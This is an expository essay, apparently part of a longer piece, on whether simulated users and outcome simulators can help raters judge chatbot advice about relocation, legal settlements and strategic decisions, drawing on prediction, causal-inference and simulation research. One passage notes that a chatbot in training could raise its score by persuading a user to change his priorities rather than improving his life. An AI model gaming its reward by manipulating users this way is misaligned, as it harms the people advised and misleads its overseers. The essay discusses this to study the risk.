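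At follow-up, 75.6% of people in the advice groups said they had followed the chatbot's advice. In the control group, where the chatbot made suggestions about hobbies, 59.5% said they had followed them. Giving the chatbot personal details about the user raised the figure for the advice groups from 73.6% to 77.7%. People followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice, and even among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed it. Nobody checked these reports. If they are roughly right, a simulated user who always follows the chatbot's advice would behave differently from about a quarter of real users.

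The advice didn't make people feel better than talking about hobbies did. Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires into a single well-being score and measured how it changed from each group's starting level. Straight after the conversation, the advice groups scored 0.09 lower than the control group, which had talked about hobbies. At follow-up they scored 0.02 lower, with a plausible range from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher, and well-being in both the advice and control groups had returned roughly to its starting level. Among people who received advice, those whose chatbot had their personal details ended up 0.05 higher than the rest, but no higher than the control group.

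People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't, by 0.11 at follow-up. This is weak evidence that the advice helped, because the same gap was 0.17 in the control group. People who act on suggestions may be more motivated to change their lives, or more inclined to tell researchers that things are going well. The trial also had no group that skipped the conversation, so it can't show whether either kind of conversation was better than none.

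These results come from one short conversation, usually about a fairly minor problem, with an extra filter that removed harmful replies. They are reassuring about that kind of use but provide little evidence about the man in Leeds, who after three weeks might only have told his landlord that he is leaving.

Even after a much longer trial, a rater could not tell whether his advice was good. An average effect near zero could mean that the advice made no difference to anyone, or that it helped half the participants and hurt the other half equally. In each condition, about 6–8% of participants got worse by clinical standards on short questionnaires about depression or anxiety. A figure of 7% both with and without advice could result if the advice harmed nobody, or if it harmed as many as 7% of people while protecting an equal number of others.

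The average also covers thousands of different suggestions. To compare "go now" with "wait a year", a developer would need to give the two answers at random to many people facing the same choice and follow them for years, and the result would still be an average.

### How well anyone can predict a life

A developer might hope that a simulator with enough information about the man could predict his own future. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest that tested how well such predictions work. In it, 160 teams predicted six outcomes for children in American cities and their families when the children were 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The teams had 12,942 pieces of information about each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's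 birth and age nine. They could also learn from the true outcomes of half the families.

The contest scored predictions by R², which is 0 for predicting the average for everyone and 1 for perfect prediction. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, such as trouble paying bills, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model that used four pieces of information did almost as well. The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes.

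An R² of 0.2 is low, but a model with that accuracy still has some use for ranking people. If predictions and outcomes follow normal distributions, the model puts two randomly chosen people in the right order about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the same study to predict 484 outcomes, in case the earlier six had been an unlucky selection. They trained thousands of models for each outcome. The median R² was 0.03, which corresponds to ordering two people correctly about 56% of the time. For 31% of the outcomes, the selected model did no better than predicting the average. The most predictable outcomes included whether the child's parents were married to each other (R² of 0.63), the child's height (0.62) and household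 income (0.53).

Most of these change slowly, so earlier records are a good guide to them. Those records are less useful for advice about a move, because the man wants to know what will happen when he breaks with his current life. Cantrell and colleagues found that combined measures were somewhat more predictable than single answers, with a median of 0.06 against 0.02. A simulator may therefore do a little better at predicting whether he will be generally short of money than whether he will miss a particular payment.

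### Why more information doesn't settle it

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the predictions had failed. They divide the expected squared error into two parts. If Y is the outcome, X is the information available and f(X) is the prediction, then

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E(Y | X))²].

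The first term on the right is *irreducible error*, which exists because people who look identical in the data still have different lives. Reducing it takes better information, not a better model. The other term is *learning error*, the gap between the model's prediction and the true average for people with that information.

Events that happen after the data end are one source of irreducible error. A girl whom the researchers call Bella had a stable childhood, but then her father died, her mother became depressed and her grades collapsed. Smaller events mattered too. A boy called Charles attended an online school and spent one term working in the basement, where he played video games. His grade average that term was 1.75, compared with a predicted 3.15. It recovered after his mother made him work upstairs.

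Other causes were present all along but missing from the data. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning, and Lola's grades were much better than predicted. Collecting more such details would reduce irreducible error, but it would make learning from the data harder because fewer people share any given combination of details. If each of the 12,942 pieces of information were a yes-or-no answer, there would be 2^12,942 combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived.

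To be useful to a rater, a simulator only has to show how likely different futures are, not foresee specific events like the death of Bella's father. The man's company might close whether or not his partner is ill, and some events, such as a parent's death, would affect him in either country. Errors about these events would partly cancel when the rater compares the two options, though a parent's illness would be harder to deal with from Canada.

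The low scores suggest that the right odds for one person are often close to the odds for people in general. Cantrell and colleagues found that their best models typically beat a model given a single piece of information by only 0.01 in R². A detailed simulation of the man's life in Canada might therefore predict little more than a statistic about people who move for a partner would, while seeming to be specific to him.

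Even that statistic could mislead, because these studies predict what happens to people given the choices they make, whereas a rater needs to know what would happen to the same person under each choice. Couples who move countries to be together may have been unusually sure of each other beforehand. If so, a simulator trained on data about them would overestimate how well the move would go for a man who has doubts.

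### Records, sequences and intentions

Supporters of simulation can reply that 4,242 families is a small sample and that newer models can learn from far more data. One such model, *life2vec*, treats the events in someone's life as a sequence, much as a language model treats words. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023) reports that the model can help predict early death and answers to personality questions.

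Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, report a contest that tested this approach more fairly. Researchers predicted which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. Some teams used government records covering about 6 million people. Others used a survey that asked 1,382 people about their health, values and plans.

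The contest used the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the people who have a child and is usually right when it predicts one. With government records, the best model scored 0.59. It found 64% of the people who had a child, and 55% of those it predicted would have one did. A version of life2vec and a fine-tuned language model both scored 0.57, slightly below a more conventional model based on decision trees. More capable language models might do better, but more data probably wouldn't help much, since the gains became marginal after about 100,000 people.

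The best model using the survey scored 0.76. Births were more common in the survey sample, which makes a high score easier, but the survey model still predicted better when the researchers compared the two models on the same people. A simple model that used only people's stated intentions about having children scored 0.64, and most of the survey models did not score higher. So asking the man in Leeds whether he wants to live in Canada may be more useful to a simulator than years of his tax and employment records.

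Chance also limits how accurate predictions can be. Sivak and colleagues simulated the luck involved in conception, pregnancy and contraception, and estimated that even an ideal model could score only about 0.86 to 0.94 on the survey task. That still leaves room to improve on 0.76. But whether a couple has a child within three years is a much narrower question than whether a move turns out well.

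### A model of one person

If people's own accounts are so informative, a developer could build a simulated user from a long interview with the man. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, did this for 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked to each person for about two hours about their life story and views. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 receives each person's interview and survey answers and predicts their answers to questions the researchers held back.

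| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers on the General Social Survey |
|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Person's demographic details | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Same person's answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

A more impressive figure often quoted from earlier work on these interviews makes the simulations look better than they are. According to *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), the simulated people matched the real people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the real people matched their own answers two weeks later. On that scale, always giving the most common answer would score about 75% in the current data. The improvement over using demographic details is still substantial, and the simulations came close to people's own consistency.

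The simulated people did much worse on choices with real money at stake, such as how much to share with a stranger. With the interview and survey answers, their average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly worse than the 0.28 from predicting the average choice for everyone. They tended to choose what would earn them the most. If the same happened with the move, a simulated version of the man might give too much weight to his salary.

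The simulations also exaggerated how much people respond to changes in their situation. In five experiments, the effects on simulated people were typically about five times as large as the effects on real people. Larger simulated effects tended to go with larger real ones (r = 0.92), which is encouraging for using simulations to rank effects by size, although five experiments are very few.

All of this concerns attitudes and choices measured at about the same time as the interview. Park and colleagues compare the simulations with people two weeks later to see how consistent people are, but they don't test whether an interview can predict what someone will do or want in five years. An interview-based simulation of the man could show a rater whether the advice fits him today, but it might be a poor guide to what he would be like once he was living in Canada.

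### A person who comes to want different things

In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some choices defeat the usual way of making decisions. Her best-known example is having a first child. Applied to the move, the argument runs:

1. To choose rationally in the usual way, the man gives each possible outcome a value and weights it by its probability.
2. Much of the value of moving depends on what his new life would be like for him.
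3. He can't know what it would be like until he has lived it.
4. Living it may also change what he cares about.
5. He therefore can't work out the values now. Even if he could, the usual method doesn't tell him whether to use his present preferences or his later ones.
6. So he can't choose rationally in the usual way, if he wants to base the choice on what his life would be like.

The third premise is a matter of degree. Someone who has already lived abroad, or lived with this partner, knows a good deal about what to expect. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman also objected in a 2015 article that we can learn whether an experience is likely to be good for us without knowing what it is like. The man could ask people who have moved for a partner. Paul replies that someone who relies on such reports gives up making the choice from his own point of view. That may matter to the man, but it seems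 to matter much less for a rater, who has to judge the man's life from outside anyway.

Another philosopher, Richard Pettigrew, suggests treating future preferences as one more thing to be uncertain about. If θ stands for a set of preferences and p(θ) is the probability that the man will have them, the value of an option is

Σ p(θ) · U(option; θ), summed over the possible preferences.

This may solve the problem of not knowing what he will want, but not the harder problem of which preferences should count when he knows they will change.

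Suppose only two things matter to him. Moving would score 2 out of 10 for career and friends and 8 for life with his partner, while staying would score 7 and 4. Today he gives career and friends 70% of the weight. After five years in Canada he would give them 30%, but if he stayed, his priorities wouldn't change.

| Priorities used | Moving | Staying |
|---|---|---|
| His priorities today | 3.8 | 6.1 |
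| His priorities after five years in Canada | 6.2 | 4.9 |

He will be glad of his choice whether he moves or stays. A rater who reads an accurate simulation of each future will see a contented man both times, with nearly equal satisfaction scores of 6.2 and 6.1. But the choice itself may have produced the gladness, and Harman warned in a 2009 article against reasoning that a choice must be right because we'll be glad we made it.

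This question does not arise in RLHS because its formula gives each user a single θ that never changes. That is reasonable for someone buying a television, who will probably still want 8K resolution when it arrives. For the move, somebody has to choose which θ to use. The obvious reason to use the man's present priorities is that he is the one asking, but they commit him to a view he might soon abandon. His later priorities belong to the person who has to live with the result, but he will have them only if he moves. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes giving some weight to each. In this example, moving is the better choice only if the later priorities get more than about 64% of the weight, and there is no agreed way to set the weights.

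Using later preferences also lets a chatbot in training raise its score by persuading the user to want something else. If it persuaded the man that his friends and career hardly matter, it could raise the score for the same move from 3.8 to 6.2 without improving anything in his life.

A developer could prevent this by recording the man's priorities before the conversation and judging every simulated future by them. But good advice sometimes works by changing people's minds, and the developer would then give the chatbot no credit for helping him see that he had been putting work first out of habit. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard argues that people can deliberately work towards values they don't yet fully hold, so the man might be moving partly to become someone who cares less about work.

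Paul proposes that someone seeking advice can choose rationally by asking whether he wants to discover what the new life would be like and who he would become. A rater can't answer that question for him, but can check whether the chatbot asked it.

### What a simulation can still show

Many consequences of the move don't depend on how he will feel in five years. He may need a visa, and his right to stay may depend on the relationship. His lease has a notice period, his professional qualifications may not be valid in Canada, and his mother may rely on him to drive her to hospital appointments. A simulation of his first six months could show that the advice overlooked one of these. The rater could then look up the visa rule, read the lease, or ask the man about his mother, without trusting the simulator's prediction.

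A simulation can also be useful without predicting whether the relationship will last. The developer can run it once assuming the couple stay together and once assuming they separate after eight months. The rater would see whether the man could still afford to come home, and whether he would have a job or a flat to return to.

Suppose one reply tells him to resign and go, while another tells him to ask for six months' unpaid leave and sublet his flat. If the couple stay together, the bold plan is worth 10 and the cautious plan 9. If they separate, the bold plan is worth −10 and the cautious plan −3. The cautious plan is better on average if the chance of separation is above 1 in 8. The rater can judge whether it is without a precise forecast. Returning to Leeds without a job would also probably be bad by either set of priorities. But the cautious plan could itself make separation more likely,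 if his partner takes the unpaid leave as a sign of doubt.

But showing raters only what is easy to simulate would bias them. Visa fees and lost income are much easier to list than the pleasure of living with someone he loves, so a simulation limited to practical matters would make staying look better than it is. The developer can reduce this bias by simulating the practical side of staying in equal detail, including the rent on two homes, the flights between them, and any date by which his partner wants an answer.

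## Legal guidance and outcomes that are rarely observed

Unlike the man in Leeds, who has to guess at both of his possible futures, someone deciding whether to settle a legal dispute has to guess at only one, because the offer states what she will get if she accepts. Suppose a warehouse worker claims that her British employer dismissed her unfairly, and the employer offers her £12,000 to drop the claim. A chatbot advises her to reject the offer and go to an employment tribunal, which would award her £30,000 if she won and nothing if she lost. The hearing would cost her £5,000 either way.

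If a worker's chance of winning is p, rejecting a £12,000 offer is worth 30,000p − 5,000 pounds on average, which is more than the offer only if p is above about 57%. A rater needs to know p, but even a real verdict doesn't reveal it, because the worker could win even if p were only 40%.

### The outcome that never happens

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, sets out the general problem. Let Y_t(u) be what would happen to person u under one course of action, t, and let Y_c(u) be what would happen to the same person under another, c. The effect of t compared with c is

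Y_t(u) − Y_c(u).

Nobody can observe the outcomes of both an action and its alternative for the same person, which Holland calls the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. He also defines an action's effect only relative to an alternative. For example, rejecting a £12,000 offer could be better than accepting it but worse than asking for £15,000.

There are two ways to make progress, and according to Holland both rest on untestable assumptions. One is to assume that a thing would respond the same way on another occasion. Someone who flicks a light switch can be fairly sure what the light would have done if they hadn't. APEL, which lets non-programmers choose between database queries, can rely on this assumption completely, because a query gives the same answer every time it runs on the same data. But nobody can return a legal dispute to its starting point and try a different strategy.

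The other way is to compare averages across many people, E(Y_t) − E(Y_c), as in a randomised trial, but that wouldn't show what is best for this particular worker either.

The evidence about settlements is also one-sided. If the worker rejects the offer, she can compare it with what the tribunal decides, but if she accepts, she never learns what the tribunal would have decided. A developer who collected hindsight feedback from real clients would therefore hear from people who rejected an offer and lost, but rarely from people who accepted far too little, because they wouldn't know they had. A chatbot trained on this feedback could learn to recommend settling almost every claim.

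### Which disputes reach a judge

A simulated hearing could in principle supply the missing outcome. The obvious way to build one is to train a model on past decisions, but the disputes that judges decide may differ from those that settle. Priest and Klein (1984) gave the best-known explanation for this difference in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*.

In their model, each dispute has a position on a line, and the person suing wins if it lies on or above a legal standard. Neither side knows the exact position, so each estimates it with some error and works out a probability of winning. They go to trial if

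P_p − P_d > (C − S) / J,

where P_p and P_d are the two sides' estimates of the chance that the person suing wins, C is their combined cost of a trial, S is their combined cost of settling, and J is the award. Otherwise some payment exists that both would prefer to a trial, and the model assumes that they agree on it. If a hearing would cost the employer £4,000 and settling is free, the worker's estimate has to exceed the employer's by more than 30 percentage points.

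*The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) uses an example to show why close cases are more likely to go to trial. Suppose a worker suing her employer thinks her case lies exactly on the legal standard, and the employer puts it one standard deviation lower. They estimate her chance of winning at 50% and 16%, a difference of 34 points, so they would go to a hearing. If both put the case two standard deviations lower, their estimates would be about 2% and 0.1%, a difference of about 2 points, and they would settle.

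Priest and Klein predicted that the share of trials won by the person suing approaches 50% as the two sides' estimates become more accurate. Klerman and Lee find only modest support for this, but strong support for the more basic idea that tried cases are not a random sample. For example, experts who reviewed medical malpractice files found that 10% of claims involving a real medical error went to trial, compared with 23% of the others.

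The selection can also work in the opposite direction. In the early thirteenth century, people who brought private criminal prosecutions could settle them. Judges later began to take jury verdicts even in settled cases, so for a while we can see the verdicts that settlement normally hides. Juries found 37% of defendants guilty in the settled cases and 82% in the cases that did not settle.

To see how this affects a simulator, suppose 1,000 unfair-dismissal claims look identical on paper. In 600 of them, the employer has a private email that would make it lose the case. The worker would lose the other 400. Suppose also that, as in the malpractice files, 10% of the strong claims and 23% of the weak ones reach a hearing, and the rest settle.

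| Claims | Worker would win | Worker would lose | Share the worker would win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided | 60 | 92 | 39% |
| Settled | 540 | 308 | 64% |

A simulator trained on the decided claims would give the worker a 39% chance of winning. Rejecting the offer would then seem worth about £6,800, well below the £12,000 offer. If her claim is like those that usually settle, rejecting is worth about £14,100, so the simulation would lead a rater to prefer the wrong advice. Training on more decided cases would only tighten its estimate around 39%. If the selection ran as it did in the thirteenth century, the error would favour rejecting offers instead, so a developer can't apply one standard correction.

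The simulator goes wrong because the email isn't in its data. It could learn the right odds for each kind of claim if its data included every fact that influenced the settlements. But each side in a dispute usually knows things that never reach a public record, such as how nervous its main witness is.

Without any assumption about the settled claims, the number that the worker would win could be anywhere from 60 to 908 of the 1,000, or 6% to 91%. That range is too wide to show whether the share is above the 57% needed to justify rejecting the offer. If the tribunal had decided 80% of the claims and workers had won the same share of them, the overall figure could be at most 52%. A rater would then know that rejecting the offer was a mistake for the average claim, whatever the settled ones were like.

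Settlement matters more in some countries than in others. Klerman and Lee put the settlement rate at about two-thirds in the United States and often 20% or lower elsewhere. Judges also dispose of many American cases without a trial. Disputes that people drop before going to court don't appear in court records in any country.

Some evidence also suggests that selection is weak. Helland, Klerman and Lee (2018), in *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, used New York records that include settlement amounts and found that settlements and judgments had very close averages and very similar distributions. They caution that models with selection can also explain these data.

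A similar gap exists in criminal law, because courts see only the cases that prosecutors bring. In *The Cases LJP Never Sees*, Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested language models on prosecutors' decisions, including decisions to drop a case for lack of evidence. The models did substantially worse on these decisions than on predicting court judgments, and the usual ways of improving them didn't eliminate the difference. A simulator's skill at predicting judgments may therefore be a poor guide to how well it handles cases that never reach court.

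### How well models predict courts

In *A general approach for predicting the behavior of the Supreme Court*, Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017) predicted about 28,000 decisions of the US Supreme Court from 1816 to 2015. Their model predicted whether the Court would reverse the decision under review, using facts such as the legal issue, the lower court and each justice's voting history. For each annual term, it learned only from earlier terms. It was right 70.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for always guessing the most common outcome of the previous ten terms, although the researchers chose ten terms because that worked well in hindsight. The model's lead was larger over the past century, but its performance against simple rules dipped under Chief Justice John Roberts, who took office in 2005.

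This is a small improvement for a court with unusually good records. The model's input also doesn't include the lawyers' arguments, so its prediction would be the same for a good brief and a bad one. It might help a rater decide whether to appeal, but not which of two drafts to file.

Katz and colleagues designed their model to use only information available before each decision. Many later studies instead give a model the facts as the court wrote them up afterwards. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) warns that in criminal cases these accounts often lean towards guilt. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) cites Medvedeva and McBride's 2023 argument that relatively few studies in this field predict future judgments. In earlier work on the European Court of Human Rights, Medvedeva and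 others found that models performed worse when they had to use documents from before the judgment. This may be partly because those documents left out relevant information.

Watson and colleagues measured the problem using 33,158 claims from UK employment tribunals. The models received a short summary of the facts and a few words describing the claim, and predicted a win, a loss or some other result. Two legal experts made predictions from the same information. Each score below is the mean of the F1 scores for the three results.

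| Predictor | Score |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek, a language model, without examples | 0.47 |
| Legal experts | About 0.51 |
| DeepSeek with five examples | 0.54 |
| Simple model using only 200 suspicious phrases | 0.56 |
| Simple model using all common phrases | 0.623 |
| Same model retrained without the 200 phrases | 0.616 |

The suspicious phrases were three-word sequences that seemed to give away the result, such as "claimant failed to". A model given only these phrases still beat the experts. But removing them before training barely lowered the score, and Watson and colleagues conclude that the rest of the text contains useful information.

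That conclusion seems somewhat too optimistic. DeepSeek chose the phrases, and on a sample of 30, its judgments about which ones revealed the result matched a law professor's only 53% of the time. Many phrases that reveal the result may have stayed in. One of the flagged phrases, "unauthorised deduction from", also looks like part of the ordinary name for a claim about unpaid wages, so the list probably contains some legitimate information. Deleting phrases also can't remove the effect of a judge's choice of which facts to mention.

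A language model may also have read about the verdict in training. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes an appeal against the US Social Security Administration that a court rejected in January 2018. The researchers asked for a prediction as of two weeks before the ruling. Two methods gave the appeal a 0% chance, but with one of them, all five statements behind the prediction described the court's decision. A method that blocked later court records gave 15%, which was less accurate but better reflected what could be known beforehand. Such leaks were less common for legal cases than for the other kinds of prediction in the study, because most legal predictions relied on precedents and procedural history from years before.

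Newer tests use recent cases to try to prevent models from recalling the outcomes. *TEMPO* (2026) includes 90 control cases from after February 2026, too late for either of its models to have learned the results. *VERDICT* (2026) uses Chinese cases that courts decided after 1 January 2025. But these come from a database of published judgments, so their descriptions of the facts may still reflect the verdict. A convincing test for legal advice would need recent cases and documents from before the decision. Even then, it would cover only disputes that a court decided.

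### What a rater can look up

Much of a legal reply needs no prediction. A rater could divide the chatbot's advice to the worker like this:

| Statement in the reply | How to judge it |
|---|---|
| A tribunal ruled for the worker in a named case | Look up the case and read it |
| She has until 14 March to bring her claim | Find the time limit and count the days |
| The settlement has to be in writing | Read the rule |
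| She has a good chance of winning | Simulate a judge |
| The employer will soon offer more | Simulate an opponent |

For other advice, such as whether a company should report a data leak, the rater might need a simulated regulator.

The statements a rater can look up matter a great deal, because a worker who misses the deadline could lose a claim she would have won. A simulation can help here even if it predicts the verdict badly. If it follows the dispute week by week and shows her still waiting for a better offer on 15 March, the rater knows to check the date. But a reply whose citations and deadlines are all correct can still be wrong to recommend rejecting £12,000, and a rater who has just confirmed three facts may trust the prediction too much.

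### Simulated judges and negotiators

Researchers have built simulated courts in which language models play the judge and the lawyers, but they have mostly tested how well the models conduct a hearing. *Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System* (2025) compares simulated criminal trials with human performance. The simulated judge was better than the human one at controlling improper cross-examination in 55% of cases, and the simulated prosecutor was better at asking lawful questions in 40%. In one trial the prosecutor asked leading questions, and the judge failed to apply basic rules about what was allowed. A survey, *LLM Agents in Law* (2026), suggests that this system could outperform human practitioners. That would be a fault in an outcome simulator, which has to include the mistakes real judges make because the worker will face a real judge.

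*Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (Chen et al., 2026) comes closer to testing outcomes. It simulates trials of 100 real Chinese civil cases, with claims, evidence and debate, and each case has a reference judgment. A language model grades the simulated judgments, so the grades depend partly on that model's standards for a good judgment. All the cases ended in a judgment, so the sample excludes disputes that settled.

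Simulated judges may also agree with each other too much. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), researchers asked various models how they would vote as a Supreme Court judge in 1,749 cases. The models' positions were closer together than those of the real justices. A developer who used several models as a panel would then understate how much the worker's chances depend on which judge she gets. The researchers didn't ask the models to imitate particular justices, though, which might have produced more variety.

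Negotiation is even harder to check, because it usually happens in private. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) tests simulated talks in which a mediator helps two sides reach an agreement. Legal experts reconstructed the mediation of 20 real disputes, and experts then compared the reconstructions with simulations on 18 points. On most points they couldn't tell which was better, and on some they preferred the simulation. But a reconstruction is an expert's idea of what happened, so these results don't show that simulated talks would reach the same agreements as the real ones, or break down when the real ones did.

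No published study seems to compare simulated settlement talks with the settlements real parties reached. The New York records contain the settlement amounts, so a developer who also had each side's file from before the talks could test whether a simulator predicts the payment better than a simple average for similar claims. A simulator that passed would show only what the employer was likely to pay. Whether the worker should accept that amount would still depend on what a tribunal would have decided.

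## Strategic and social decisions that other people respond to

A warehouse worker negotiates with one employer, but a café owner who changes her prices has to consider how every customer and every other café in town may respond. A union planning a strike and a government threatening sanctions also have to consider the responses of many others. To simulate the consequences of advice on such decisions, a developer has to predict how other people will react, sometimes including their reactions to the prediction itself.

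### Rivals who don't react

Suppose the café owner sells 1,000 coffees a week at £4 and each costs her £2 to make, so she earns £2,000. One chatbot reply advises her to cut the price to £3.50, and another to keep it at £4. A simulator in which the other cafés keep charging £4 shows her selling 1,600 coffees and earning £2,400 after the cut, so a rater prefers that advice. But if the café across the road matches the cut, she might sell only 1,100 and earn £1,650. Cutting the price is the better advice only if the chance of a matching cut is below about 53%.

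A simulator can make this mistake even with good data. Perhaps the owner has often held one-day sales at £3.50, and the café across the road never responded. Her records correctly show that the lower price raises sales by 60%, but a permanent cut gives the rival a reason to respond, and the pattern no longer holds. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument, now called the *Lucas critique*, about government policy in 1976. Patterns in historical data depend on how people make decisions, which may change when the policy does. Records of more one-day sales would make the 60% figure more precise, but wouldn't help predict the effect of a permanent cut.

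The effect of advice also depends on how many people receive it. If a chatbot tells one driver to take a side road around a traffic jam, she might save ten minutes, but if it tells 2,000 drivers, the side road jams too. A rater who sees a simulation of one driver will approve of the reply, and training will then make the model give it to more drivers. The developer needs to simulate what happens when everyone who asks gets the same answer.

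### Predictions that change what they predict

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank decides that an applicant is likely to default on a loan and charges her more interest, which makes her more likely to default. A prediction can also make its outcome less likely. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) mentions a disease forecast that looks wrong afterwards because it prompted drastic public health measures.

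Ordinary machine learning assumes that outcomes come from a fixed distribution, D. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with D(m), the distribution that results when people act on the predictions of model m. They define a model's *performative risk* as

PR(m) = the average error of m on outcomes drawn from D(m).

Suppose 6% of a bank's applicants would default at its lowest interest rate, and every percentage point of predicted risk adds 0.4 points to the true risk. If the bank predicts 20%, then 14% default. After retraining on this result, its model predicts 14%, and 11.6% default. With repeated retraining, the prediction and the default rate both converge to 10%. Perdomo and colleagues call a model at this point *performatively stable*, because retraining no longer changes it. They prove that retraining reaches a stable point if the error measure has a suitable shape and outcomes don't respond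 too strongly to predictions.

A developer who checked the stable model against real loans would find it exactly right on average. Yet if the bank had treated everyone as safe, only 6% would have defaulted, so the prediction causes four in ten defaults. The model's average squared error, the measure it was trained to minimize, is 0.09. Always predicting 0% would give 0.06, because fewer borrowers would default. According to *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), retraining can settle on the model with the highest performative risk.

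A simulator that helps train a chatbot could come to match reality closely while the chatbot's advice made everyone worse off. This risk arises when the chatbot advises many people and the developer then uses data on what they did to check or retrain the simulator. A forecast that only a rater sees can't cause this directly.

### Simulated crowds

Predicting how customers will react as a group should be easier than predicting how one customer will, because individual quirks partly cancel out. Gupta (2026) reports in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* that models built to imitate particular people don't yet reproduce those people's views. In July 2026, *Nature* published a large test by Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues. They gave GPT-4 the designs of 70 American survey experiments, which had involved more than 119,000 people, and had it answer as invented participants,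 each with a stated age, education, political party and other traits.

According to taz's *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?*, the effects GPT-4 simulated were mostly in the right direction but about twice as large as the real ones. Human predictions were exaggerated in the same way. GPT-4 was much less accurate on 15 large studies with field experiments. La Nueva España's *Inteligencia artificial y encuestas electorales* (2026) adds that GPT-4 was usually right about which attempts at persuasion would work better.

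If a simulator predicts twice the true effect of every option, a rater can still use it to choose between two leaflets that cost the same, but she may choose wrongly when one option is to do nothing. Suppose a charity's leaflet costs £1.50 per household and raises donations by £1 per household. The simulator predicts £2, so she approves a campaign that loses 50p per household.

*Can AI replace human subjects?* reports a similar test in which GPT-4 replaced the participants in 154 psychology experiments. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another. Good advice often depends on interactions. A discount might attract students but not pensioners, so whether it suits a café depends on who lives nearby. Where the original studies had found no effect, GPT-4 produced a significant one 71.6% of the time. Such false positives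 do little harm when a rater is comparing two equally good replies, but they can make a useless plan look better than no plan.

Training a language model to be an assistant may be part of the problem. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* describes a comparison based on about 208,000 participants in hundreds of experiments. Models trained only to predict text predicted people's answers better than the assistants built from them, and the gap has grown with newer generations. A developer might therefore simulate customers better with a model that hasn't had the assistant training.

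Another option is to ask a model to predict an experiment's result without having it play the participants. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, report 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments, with worse performance on those involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas. The experiments came from well-known economics papers, so the model's training data might have included some of the results.

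Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, guarded against this by using only papers that appeared after each model's knowledge cutoff. The models read the researchers' published plans and forecast the effects. On 862 effects from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for predicting the average effect from the other papers. The line of best fit between Astra's forecasts and the results had a slope of 0.86, where 1 would be ideal, so its forecasts weren't twice too large.

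The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. Each model gave a range meant to contain the result 80% of the time, and for five of the six models it did so 75% to 83% of the time. Wider ranges went with larger errors, so a developer could use the width of the range to decide when to warn raters that a forecast is unreliable or when to withhold it.

This is the strongest evidence so far that a model can predict what an intervention does to a group of people. Vivalt cautions that well-documented studies may be the easiest to forecast. The evidence is also limited for advice that other people respond to, because 37 of the 39 papers she started with used randomised designs, and a trial usually involves too few people for everyone else to adapt. For example, a trial might find that a training course helps jobseekers find work, even though some of them are taking jobs that other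 people would have got. A model that forecast the trial's result perfectly would then overstate the benefit of offering the course to the whole country.

### War games

War games deal with how opponents react, and some include human players for comparison. In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), 214 national security experts played out a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. They worked in 48 teams that advised the US president over two rounds and could choose from 21 actions. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams playing the same game, including the discussions between team members.

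GPT-3.5's teams chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4's teams did so for 10 and GPT-4o's for 9, so the more capable models weren't closer to the experts. Compared with the experts, all the models were more in favour of holding fire unless fired upon, and the two newer ones were more willing to let an AI-enabled weapon choose targets. The researchers say the simulated discussions had a "farcical harmony". The choices didn't change significantly when the researchers described all the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths.

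The last result is probably the most worrying for a rater comparing two plans for handling a rival. She will want to know how each plan would fare against a cautious rival and a reckless one, but with these models she might see much the same response from both. The game also tested only part of what such a simulation needs. Teams didn't have to deal with an opponent's reaction, because their first choices had no effect on what they faced in the second round.

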